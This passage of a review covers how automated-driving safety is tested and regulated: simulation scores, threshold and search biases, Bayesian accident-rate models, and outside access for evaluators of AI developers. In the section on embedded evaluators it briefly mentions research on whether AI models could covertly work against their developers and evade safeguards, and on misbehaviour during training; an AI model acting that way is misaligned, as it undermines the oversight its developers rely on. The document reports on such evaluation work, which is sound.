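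American practice differs most because manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a driving system before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls, and in 2021 it began requiring companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. A manufacturer may publish a simulation score, but federal rules require neither a score nor evidence that the simulator is credible.

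The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It provides for authorisation before use and monitoring afterwards. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027 and was still preparing many of the detailed rules on evidence.

### Outside access to AI developers

Outside evaluators of large AI models usually get more than one number, since they can send the model text and read its replies, but many researchers consider this too little. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can inspect and modify a model can find failures that questioning alone would miss, and that auditors also need information about how the developer built it. In its founding framework, AVERI similarly argues for deep,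 secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Developers reply that their models are valuable and could be dangerous if stolen. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) accepts this concern but adds that evaluators need privacy too, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust. Secure enclaves can protect both sides when the evaluator knows in advance what to run. They are much less useful for open-ended investigations, where each answer leads to a new question and some of the evidence is what employees remember.

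Outside evaluators also often lack control over what they publish. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said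 that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The terms vary a lot.

| Evaluator | Subject | Some of the limits |
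|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
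| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The access includes some source code, training data and conversations with staff, which is far more than any driving test in the literature has offered an outsider but much less than an employee has. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still considers the projects worthwhile. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and argues that OpenAI has the final say on too much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of the limits largely matches the evaluators'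 own announcements.

The most useful contract term for other kinds of testing may be what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can describe how that affects its conclusions. A tester of self-driving systems could ask for the same right while revealing almost nothing confidential. Next to the failure rate, the tester could state who ran the simulator, who computed the score and what nobody outside the company could check.

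Anthropic's programme was less settled in early October, and the company acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were still open. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic said it was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

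These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois has passed a law that will require some audits from January 2028. AI developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them.

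## Which dangers does a single score miss?

The score and its threshold define which runs count as failures. If that definition leaves out something harmful or includes something harmless, the test has *score bias*. The failure rate might then measure the wrong danger, even if an outside tester could verify every score.

Estimator bias is the gap between an estimator's average result and the true p, which is defined only after the tester has decided what counts as a failure. The proof that AMS is unbiased therefore does not rule out score bias. Extra simulations do not reduce score bias either, because they only make the estimate of the wrong event's probability more precise.

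### Four runs and three scores

Consider four hypothetical runs:

- Tailgating: the car follows another at 30 metres per second with a steady gap of 2 metres.
- Near miss: the car is 8 metres behind a slower one and closing at 8 metres per second. It brakes at 8 metres per second squared and matches the other car's speed with 4 metres to spare.
- Touch: the car rolls into the one ahead at 0.5 metres per second.
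- Crash: the car hits a stationary one at 15 metres per second.

| Run | Minimum TTC | Minimum distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | infinite | 2 m | no impact |
| Near miss | 1 s | 4 m | no impact |
| Touch | 0 s | 0 m | 0.5 m/s |
| Crash | 0 s | 0 m | 15 m/s |

The three scores put these runs in different orders, from most to least dangerous:

| Score | Order |
|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | touch and crash (tied), near miss, tailgating |
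| Minimum distance | touch and crash (tied), tailgating, near miss |
| Impact speed | crash, touch, near miss and tailgating (tied) |

The choice of score also changes the failure probability, p. Suppose a million runs include 500 with tailgating, 100 with near misses, 20 with touches and 1 with a crash, and the rest are harmless. If failure means a time to collision (TTC) below 0.1 seconds, the touches and the crash count, and the rate is 21 per million. If it means a gap of less than 3 metres, the tailgating counts too, and the rate is 521 per million. If it means an impact above 5 metres per second, only the crash counts, and the rate is 1 per million. These rates contain no estimation error, so they differ only because the definition of failure differs.

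The wrong score can make the more dangerous of two cars look safer. Suppose a second car has 5 touches and 5 crashes per million runs. By TTC, it fails 10 times per million runs, compared with 21 for the first car, so it looks about twice as safe even though it has five times as many serious crashes.

### What the smallest time-to-collision leaves out

TTC is zero at the moment of contact, however fast the cars are moving, so it leaves out severity. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, review several measures that include it. The simplest is *delta-v*, the change in a car's speed during a collision. If m₁ is the mass of the car and m₂ that of the vehicle it hits, then

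Δv = impact speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

One published model relates this to the probability that the collision is fatal:

P ≈ ( Δv / 31.74 m/s )⁴

In our crash, between cars of equal mass, Δv is 7.5 metres per second and P is about 1 in 320. In the touch, P is 810,000 times lower. The model is probably not accurate for such a light contact, but a score that treats the two as equal clearly misses a large difference in danger.

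Impact speed alone also leaves out mass. If the car hits a truck ten times as heavy at the same 15 metres per second, Δv rises to 13.6 metres per second and P rises to 3.4%, eleven times its earlier value.

Delta-v is a poor guide for a search, though, because every run without a collision gets the same value, as in a pass/fail test.

The minimum also leaves out duration. Suppose that in one run TTC drops to 1.5 seconds for half a second, and in another it stays at 2 seconds for 4 seconds while the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 2.7. The minimum ranks the short dip as more dangerous. *Time exposed TTC* instead counts how long TTC spends below a chosen limit, and *time integrated TTC* also takes into account how far below the limit it is. With a limit of 3 seconds:

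| Run | Minimum TTC | Time exposed | Time integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short dip | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 s² |
| Long approach | 2 s | 4 s | 1 × 4 = 4 s² |

Westhofen and colleagues consider the integrated version more accurate than the exposed one, but do not think anyone can yet say which way of summarising a run is best in general.

Neither version detects the tailgater, whose TTC is infinite throughout. TTC is calculated as if the car ahead will keep its present speed, but that car may brake. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the 2-metre gap closes in 0.7 seconds, before a typical human driver would have reacted. *Time headway*, the time the tailgater needs to reach the other car's present position, does detect this danger. Here it is 2/30, or about 0.07 seconds. According to Westhofen and colleagues, regulators in several countries use headway in their recommendations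 and as a threshold for fines.

All three scores in the example leave out fault. A car that rear-ends a stationary vehicle because its software failed to detect it gets the same score as a car that had no time to stop when another driver swerved in front of it. An engineer needs to fix the software in the first case but may have nothing to fix in the second.

The formula leaves out other harms. If the tested car brakes for a shadow and two cars behind it collide with each other, the score may show nothing unusual, because it only compares the tested car with each of the others. It also does not register when the tested car runs a red light on an empty road. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport laboratory TRL, sorts possible measures of automated driving into six categories: traffic violations, breaches of a safety margin, driving style, unfinished trips, hazard perception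 and feedback from people. TTC belongs only to the safety margin category.

Some dangers go undetected whatever score is used. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) point out that a search can reveal only dangers that the scenario parameters influence and the simulator computes accurately. If no parameter in X can put a pedestrian on the road, even a perfectly designed score will never fall because of a pedestrian.

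### When one unit hides another

Robustness can cover more dangers because the tester can write several requirements into one formula. But if the requirements use different units, one of them can determine the score even when the others matter too.

Suppose a car has to stay below 120 kilometres per hour and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm). "And" becomes a minimum:

ρ = min over t of min( 120 − speed, 4780 − rpm )

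At a steady 90 kilometres per hour and 3,000 rpm, the margins are 30 and 1,780, so the score is 30. If the engine runs at 4,700 rpm instead, its margin falls to 80, but the score is still 30. A search guided by the score therefore cannot detect that the engine is close to its limit.

With "or", which becomes a maximum, the larger number hides the smaller one. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car that has to be going faster than 20 whenever its engine is above 4,000 rpm. This is the same as requiring that either the engine is at or below 4,000 rpm or the speed is above 20:

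ρ = min over t of max( 4000 − rpm, speed − 20 )

At 2,000 rpm and a speed of 50, the two parts are 2,000 and 30. The score is the larger of the two, so the speed could change a great deal without affecting it. This matters in practice because most industrial requirements have the form "if this happens, the system must do that", which translates into an "or".

With the threshold at zero, the choice of units affects only how well the score guides the search. The same runs fail, so p stays the same. With any other threshold, the choice of units can also change p, since a threshold of 10 would mean 10 kilometres per hour for one requirement and 10 rpm for the other.

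Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of units affects a search. They used a simulated automatic transmission with limits on both speed and engine rpm, and multiplied the speed and its limit by the same factor, which doesn't change what the requirement allows. They then ran Breach, a widely used falsification tool, 30 times on each of five versions of the requirement. The table gives the average number of successful searches out of 30 for Breach and for their own method.

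| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit method (UCB1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Measuring speed in units a tenth of the size, which multiplies the speed values by 10, made Breach fail almost every time, probably because the speed limit was easier to break than the rpm limit. The search follows whichever margin is the smaller number. That is always the speed margin when speed is multiplied by 0.01, but usually the rpm margin when it is multiplied by 10.

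The obvious remedy is to rescale the margins. One option is to divide each variable by its range, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the range in advance. Another is to divide each margin by its limit. For the near mid-air collision rule described earlier, this gives

max( horizontal / 500 − 1, vertical / 100 − 1 )

If two aircraft are 1,000 feet apart horizontally and their vertical separation shrinks from 400 feet to 150, the original score stays at 500, but the rescaled score falls from 3 to 1. A search using the rescaled score would therefore detect that they are getting closer. Rescaling is simple, but it assumes that being at twice the horizontal limit is as safe as being at twice the vertical limit.

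Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins at all. Their method treats the requirements as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one by playing them. At each step the algorithm picks one requirement, tries to reduce its margin, and calculates

gain = ( largest margin so far − latest margin ) / largest margin so far

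A drop from 2,000 rpm to 1,000 and a drop from 40 kilometres per hour to 20 both give a gain of 0.5, so the units cancel out. The UCB1 version adds a bonus to the gain of requirements it has rarely tried, then picks the requirement with the highest total. For an "or", the algorithm measures one part only at moments when the car violates the other. In the engine example, it would look for low speeds only while the engine was above 4,000 rpm.

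As the table shows, this method succeeded about equally often in every unit. Even without rescaling, UCB1 had a higher average success rate than Breach on all 11 types of requirement in the study.

The algorithm needs a separate margin for each requirement, which is a drawback when the test is confidential. The manufacturer could still return one number per run if the tester named the requirement to score each time. But the tester would then learn how close the system comes to each limit, which the combined score partly hides.

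### Many versions of one failure

A search can also fail by finding the same problem repeatedly. Suppose a car crashes when low sun hides a stopped truck, and also when heavy rain makes it misjudge the lane. An optimiser starts with a bright, dry day and lowers the sun slightly. The score falls, so it keeps lowering the sun until the car crashes. It then tries small variations, with the sun half a degree lower or the truck 2 metres closer. After 1,000 crashes, the engineers have found only the low-sun fault and still don't know about the one in heavy rain.

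This is *search bias*. Unlike score bias, it can hide failures that the score counts. The crashes in the rain would have scored below the threshold if the optimiser had tried them. AMS spreads its search over many scenarios, but it can still lose a group of failures, as discussed earlier.

Neurohr and colleagues suggest running the optimiser repeatedly with different starting points and step sizes. If one starting point in ten leads to the rain crashes, ten random starts have a 35% chance of missing them all, and it takes 29 starts to bring that below 5%. In practice the tester doesn't know how many failure regions there are or how easy each one is to reach, so it is hard to decide when to stop.

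Optimisers usually rely on small changes to a scenario causing small changes in the score. Neurohr and colleagues warn that this may not hold for cars that use machine learning to interpret sensor data, because a tiny change in an image can change what the software recognises.

Using more starting points does not reduce score bias. An optimiser that minimises time to collision (TTC) would still rate steady tailgating as perfectly safe, even if it started from a million scenarios.

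### Experiments that change the score

The rescaling experiment isolates the score's effect on the search, because the system, the requirement and the search algorithm stay the same. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) compares scores that measure different things, although its main aim is to reduce a large set of test scenarios to a few representative ones.

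In one of the team's two scenarios, the tested car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, and a truck and another car block its view. The team varied where the tested car started, how long the pedestrian waited and how fast the other car drove. To find dangerous combinations, they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new scenario using a surrogate model. They guided the search with either the distance between car and pedestrian along their paths or the *worst-time-to-collision*, which is how soon the two could collide if both moved in the worst possible way.

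After about 400 runs, tests with either score had found the same narrow band of dangerous scenarios, in which the car and pedestrian reach the crossing at about the same time. The scores differed only in how they graded the runs. When the team grouped runs by how the score changed over time, the distance score produced two groups, high and low danger, while the worst-time-to-collision score produced three. The team then picked 32 runs to represent the whole set.

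The other scenario was a T-junction where a second car tries to arrive at the same moment as the tested one. The team ran about 300 simulations with three scores: straight-line distance, worst-time-to-collision and *traffic quality*, which rates the traffic around the car as a whole. Each score again led to one region of crashes, and traffic quality separated it most sharply from the safe runs. This comparison is less reliable because the tested car's driving style also varied between cautious, normal and aggressive, which could explain differences between the results.

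In the T-junction results, crashes caused by the tested car also ended up in the same group as crashes caused by the other car, whichever score the team used.

It is encouraging that the scores identified the same dangerous regions, but these were easy cases. Each scenario had only three parameters and a single dangerous region, and one of the parameters hardly mattered at the pedestrian crossing. The scores also mostly measured some form of closeness. Schütt and colleagues did not compare any of them with a measure of severity, and neither scenario involved steady tailgating, for which TTC and distance give conflicting results. With the 426 parameters of the OpenPilot test, searches guided by different scores would have many more ways to end up in different places.

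Moving the threshold can matter as much as changing the score. In O'Kelly and colleagues' lidar test, raising the TTC threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds multiplied the failure rate by 150. Researchers agree little on where to set thresholds. For *time to brake*, the time left before braking can no longer prevent a collision, Westhofen and colleagues found limits of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 second in the literature, depending on the purpose. Neurohr and colleagues describe a proposal to fit thresholds to scenarios that people have labelled as critical or not. This would tie the threshold to people's judgement of danger, though not to actual harm.

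### Which scores suit which situations

Time to collision (TTC) works well when one car follows another and much less well when their paths cross. For example, two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, approach a junction at right angles at 10 metres per second. The centre of one reaches the crossing point after 2.0 seconds and the centre of the other after 2.7. The rear of the first car clears the shared patch of road just 0.07 seconds before the front of the second enters it. Yet TTC is infinite for the whole run, because the cars will never touch at their present speeds.

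If the later car arrives a tenth of a second sooner, the cars collide and the minimum TTC is zero. The score jumps from the safest value to the most dangerous, with no intermediate values to guide AMS. *Post-encroachment time*, the time between one car leaving the shared area and the other entering it, shrinks gradually as the two arrival times get closer. It would be 0.07 seconds in the near miss.

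The review covers many such measures. Here are some that suit particular situations:

| Situation | Suitable measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a slower car ahead | TTC | how soon the cars would collide |
| Following at a steady distance | Time headway | how little time there is to react |
| Crossing another car's path | Post-encroachment time | how narrowly the cars missed each other |
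| Avoiding a collision by braking | Brake threat number | required braking divided by available braking |
| Approaching a pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian risk index | how late the car is to stop, and its likely impact speed |
| Comparing collisions | Delta-v | how severe the impact was |

Westhofen and colleagues showed how a tester might choose measures, using an example in which an automated car turns left across oncoming traffic. They started with 43 measures and removed those that did not fit. Some were designed for pedestrians or for following another car. They removed TTC and seven related measures because these depend on predicting a collision, and a simple motion model often fails to predict one at a junction. Others did not rank scenarios finely enough or seemed unlikely to reflect the real danger. Fourteen remained, including post-encroachment time and the acceleration needed to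 avoid a crash.

The procedure is useful mainly for ruling out bad choices. Some of the remaining fourteen measures would be dangerous to use alone. One is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a car brakes abruptly. A car that drives straight into another without braking has almost no jerk until the impact, so its approach looks very smooth by this measure. Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining the remaining measures where possible.

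They also acknowledge that many of their assessments rest on expert judgement, because they could find no published evidence. One of those judgements was to reject worst-time-to-collision for the left turn because it does not separate harmless passes well enough from close encounters. A year later, Schütt and colleagues used it at two junctions and found the same dangerous regions as with other scores. The manoeuvres were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier judgement, but it suggests that a tester should try a score on the actual scenario before rejecting it.

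### The case for keeping one score

Many of these problems come from a poorly chosen score, and a tester can often design a better one. For example, the score could be the minimum TTC if there is no collision, and the negative of the impact speed if there is one. Our near miss then scores 1, the touch −0.5 and the crash −15. With a threshold of 0, every collision counts as a failure, and with a threshold of −5, only the serious ones do. The near misses still guide the search in both cases.

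Corso and colleagues describe a similar score for finding the most likely failure. It rates a passing run by how close the run came to failing, and a failing run by the negative of its probability.

This score still rates tailgating as perfectly safe. For runs without a collision, the tester could instead use the smaller of time to collision and time headway. Both are in seconds, so they can be compared directly, and the tailgater scores 0.07. If the near miss happened at low speed, this ranks tailgating as far more dangerous than the near miss, and someone has to decide whether that is right.

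Building fault into f is harder. A natural rule would excuse any crash that braking could not have prevented. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 30 metres per second and another car cuts in 5 metres ahead at 20 metres per second. To avoid hitting it, the tested car would have to slow down at 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres per second squared. If its brakes can manage only 8, the rule would excuse the crash.

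But the same rule would excuse the tailgater. If the car 2 metres ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the tailgater reacts half a second later, it would need to brake at 16 to avoid a collision. Fault also has to depend on how the car got into that position. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a formal model of safe driving, accounts for this by defining minimum distances a car must keep. The tailgater was already closer than the required distance before anyone braked, so it would be at fault.

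Westhofen and colleagues note that critics have found gaps in this model, including its treatment of road surfaces, slopes and errors in perception. Norden and colleagues are sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that excluding scenarios in which the car is not at fault leads to logical inconsistencies, rapidly growing rule books and subjective decisions. Their objections are a good reason to publish the fault rule and to report crashes with and without applying it, but not to ignore fault.

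Corso and colleagues describe another option, a search that penalises scenarios in which the surrounding cars break traffic rules. This suits falsification, where engineers want failures they can learn from. But the penalty would make the car look safer than it is in an estimate of the failure probability p, because real drivers do break the rules.

A single explicit score is also easier to audit than a mixture. With access to the logs, a regulator can recalculate the minimum TTC of any run and check it against the threshold. If the score combines ten measures with different weights, it is much harder to tell why one car did better than another, or whether someone chose the weights to produce that result. Neurohr and colleagues also point out that TTC uses few inputs and is efficient to optimise, while measures that cover more influences take more computing.

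The argument for a single score is strongest when the test covers a narrow task, such as following other cars on a highway, and the tester knows which harm matters most. It is much weaker for a car that drives through a whole city. Simpson, Neurohr and colleagues, and Westhofen and colleagues all conclude that assessing automated driving takes several metrics. Neurohr and Westhofen both worked on the last two papers, so the agreement is less independent than it seems, but the examples of the tailgater and the crossing cars show why the conclusion is probably right.

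## What does a single overall failure rate hide?

Even if each run were scored perfectly, averaging thousands of runs into one failure rate would hide where the failures happen and whom they hurt. The rate also depends on how often the system meets difficult conditions.

### One system, several failure rates

A car's overall accident rate rises with its share of difficult miles. Suppose a car has 0.1 accidents per million miles in easy conditions and 10 in difficult ones. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 accidents per million miles if 10% of its miles are difficult, and 5.05 if 50% are.

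The average can even rank two cars in the wrong order. Suppose the first car's maker tests it on 50% difficult miles. A second car has twice the first car's accident rate in both conditions, but its maker tests it on only 10% difficult miles. The second car's overall rate is 2.18 per million miles, which makes it look more than twice as safe as the first.

Reporting a rate for each condition avoids this, but it takes more data. Estimating each rate with a 10% error requires about 100 failures in that condition, and the car would have to drive a billion miles to produce that many in the easy condition. In simulation, the tester can run AMS separately for each condition, which takes much less testing.

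### When accident-free miles make the prediction worse

Popov (2025) concludes in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that assessors should probably avoid models with a single accident rate. He studies cars on public roads, but the same mathematics applies to simulated runs. He calls a model "black-box" if it ignores driving conditions, however much the assessor knows about the software.

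The models Popov criticises are Bayesian. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible accident rates, and updates it as the cars drive. He uses Beta distributions, which make the update simple. A Beta(2, 299) prior carries the same weight as 2 miles with accidents and 299 without, so the expected rate is 2/301, or 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. After another 127 accident-free miles, it falls to 2/428, or 4.7.

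A *univariate* model has one failure rate for all miles. Popov instead gives each of five operating conditions its own rate, and treats the share of miles in each condition as uncertain too. His Dirichlet prior for the shares carries the weight of 100 miles of evidence. The expected overall rate is each condition's expected share times its expected rate, summed over the five conditions.

In his main example, a fleet of five cars drives 500 miles without an accident. The cars spend far more of those miles in condition 1, the most dangerous, than expected under the prior.

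| Condition | Miles driven | Expected share, before | Expected share, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 123 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 109 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 76 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 65 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Overall | 500 | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

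The overall rate rises only because the shares change; the expected rate falls in every condition. With the original shares, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95.

The result therefore depends on treating the test miles as evidence of how people will use the cars. That makes sense if customers drove those miles. But if engineers sent the cars to difficult roads on purpose, the mix reflects only their plan, and the prediction should improve. The result also depends on the weight of the prior. If the prior counted as 100,000 miles of evidence instead of 100, the new miles would hardly change the shares, and the overall rate would again fall to about 1.95.

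Popov warns that conditions in testing may differ from those after deployment. His model lets an assessor account for this by combining the five rates with any expected mix of conditions, which a single rate doesn't allow. He accepts that ignoring the mix may be justified for a large fleet whose average use stays stable.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so in *conservative Bayesian inference* they state only how confident they are that the accident rate is at or below a target, and the lowest rate that is physically possible. The method then uses whichever prior fits these statements and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

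Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 per million miles, and the cars then drive a million miles without an accident. How confident can the assessor be that the rate is at most 2 per million? The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 per million and 10% just above 2 per million. The chance of a million accident-free miles is 37% at the lower rate and 13.5% at the higher one, so confidence rises to

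0.9 × 0.37 / ( 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.135 ) ≈ 96%

This protects against an optimistic prior but not against a change in driving conditions, because the method still uses one overall rate. Popov compared it with the other models after the 500 accident-free miles. The table gives the confidence that the accident rate is at or below each limit.

| Model | 1 per 1,000 miles | 2 per 1,000 miles | 3 per 1,000 miles |
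|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 2.8% | 41.2% | 82.1% |
| One overall rate | 5.4% | 56.0% | 91.2% |
| Conservative inference | 2.8% | 53.6% | 92.6% |
| One rate per condition | 2.3% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

Two of the figures for conservative inference look too high. Popov's formula gives 53.6% only if the whole 41.2% is at a rate of 1 per 1,000 miles, but his prior puts just 2.8% at or below that rate. The least favourable prior would put the 41.2% at exactly 2 per 1,000, and confidence would then stay at 41.2%. By the same reasoning, the 92.6% should be 82.1%. Both corrected figures are higher than those from the model with a separate rate for each condition, so his main point still holds.

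He also objects that accidents lower the method's confidence too much. If the cars have two accidents in the 500 miles, its confidence in a rate of at most 2 per 1,000 miles drops to about 1 in 31,000. This happens because the least favourable prior then puts the 41.2% at the lowest possible rate, 1 per 100,000 miles, where two accidents in 500 miles would be almost impossible.

Conservative inference is appealing because it requires little from the assessor. It needs three numbers to describe the prior, while Popov's example needs fifteen. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, present it as a way to combine partial prior knowledge with test results. The team includes Popov and two developers of the method. They do not address his examples, but say that models that assume a constant failure probability can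 be a useful approximation even when that assumption doesn't strictly hold.

Popov made up all his examples because he knew of no public data that break down miles and accidents by condition in enough detail. Their accident rates are also unrealistic. The prior's rate of 2.29 accidents per 1,000 miles is nearly 800 times the human crash rate in the Michigan study.

His model assumes that accidents on successive miles are independent and that the rates in different conditions are unrelated. Under the second assumption, a million safe miles in the city would provide no evidence about the accident rate on the highway. He concedes that one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. At the opposite extreme, a model with a single rate treats each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition. A realistic model would fall between the two.

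### A precise estimate for the wrong traffic

In a simulation test, P0 sets the mix of conditions. If that mix differs from real traffic, even an unbiased method will estimate the wrong failure rate. Suppose P0 leaves out a situation that occurs in 1 in 1,000 real runs, such as a police officer directing traffic, and the car fails in half of those runs. If the car fails in 1 in 10,000 of all other runs, the test will return 1 in 10,000, while the true rate is about 6 in 10,000.

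A tester who knows the failure rate in each condition, but not how often each condition occurs, should report the overall rate as a range. In the example of the easy and difficult miles, if between 5% and 20% of miles are difficult, the overall rate is between 0.6 and 2.1 accidents per million miles.

The failure rate under P0 can differ from the true rate by at most the largest error P0 makes in the probability of any set of scenarios. This limit is too loose to help when failures are rare. If the largest error is one percentage point, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 under P0 is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 1%.

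Zhao and colleagues propose checking the simulator by comparing failure rates. The tester chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, runs similar scenarios on the road and in simulation, and calculates how confident one can be that the two estimated rates differ by no more than the tolerance. Part of any difference is due to chance, which more runs reduce, and the rest comes from the simulator.

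They illustrate this with invented counts of near misses, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95%.

| Stage | On the road | In simulation | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| More simulated runs | the same | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Better simulator | the same | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | over 95% |

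The tester then does 50,000 runs in the improved simulator and gets a rate of 2.83%. After allowing for the tolerance, Zhao and colleagues put the real rate between 0.7% and 5.0% with 90% confidence. But the 500 road runs alone give a narrower range at the same confidence, 2.1% to 4.7%. The simulated runs become useful only if the tester can certify a much smaller tolerance, which requires more road runs.

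The check is even weaker for rare failures. If p is 1 in 10,000, a tolerance of 2 percentage points is 200 times p, and 500 road runs would probably contain no failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation doesn't cover such cases and suggest a Bayesian version as future work.

They also note that similar rates can come from very different failures. A simulator that makes the car fail too often in rain and too rarely in low sun could match the real overall rate by coincidence. Comparing the rates separately for each condition would reveal the mismatch, but would require even more road runs.

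### An average that hides who gets hurt

Even an accurate P0 doesn't show who bears the risk. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers in the US and cut road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Deaths have fallen by three quarters, but Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expects the public would reject these cars and thinks it would have good reason to.

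In a less extreme example, no one inside the cars dies, but pedestrian deaths triple. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on US roads. Tripling that gives about 22,600, so total deaths would still fall by more than 40%.

Koopman uses the term *risk hot spot* for a pattern of incidents that share a feature, such as a type of victim, a broken traffic rule or a design fault. Giving pedestrian deaths extra weight in the average doesn't solve the problem, he argues, because enough benefit to passengers can still outweigh them. He prefers separate limits, all of which a car must meet. For example, it must cause no more harm overall than human drivers and must not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group.

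Both examples are hypothetical, and much of the argument is a prediction about public acceptance. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could object that rejecting the cars in the first example would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman agrees that saving lives is good, but he expects acceptance to begin with cars that meet the other limits too, even if they save somewhat fewer lives at first. The objection also doesn't apply when engineers can fix the hot spot without making the car more dangerous elsewhere.

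A tester who knows what X means can check whether the failing scenarios that AMS finds are concentrated in particular groups. But checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. In simulation, the tester can check a suspicious group with new runs.

### Measuring the safe part of the scenario space

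Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) do without P0 in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, arguing that the traffic data needed for a crash rate are too hard to collect for every kind of driving. Their *volume-based* method gives equal weight to all scenarios within fixed limits and reports the share that are dangerous, for example because the minimum TTC is 1 second or less. Mathematically, this share is still a failure probability, with a uniform distribution in place of P0, and as a single number it doesn't show which scenarios are safe.

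Zhou and colleagues claim that for highly automated vehicles this share gives roughly the same safety ranking as a crash rate. They assume that the scenarios in which only one of the two vehicles fails are about equally probable, because they expect good vehicles to differ mainly in rare, borderline scenarios. But one rare scenario can be a thousand times as probable as another. A car that fails in many scenarios that almost never occur could therefore rank below one that fails in a few that drivers meet every week, even if it crashes less often.

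The share of dangerous scenarios also depends on the limits set for the scenarios and the length of each run. The team let the starting gap between two cars vary from 5 to 100 metres. Allowing gaps of up to 200 metres would add mostly safe scenarios and make every car look safer. For the same car-following model, the dangerous share was 3.6% in runs of a fifth of a second and 17% in five-second runs.

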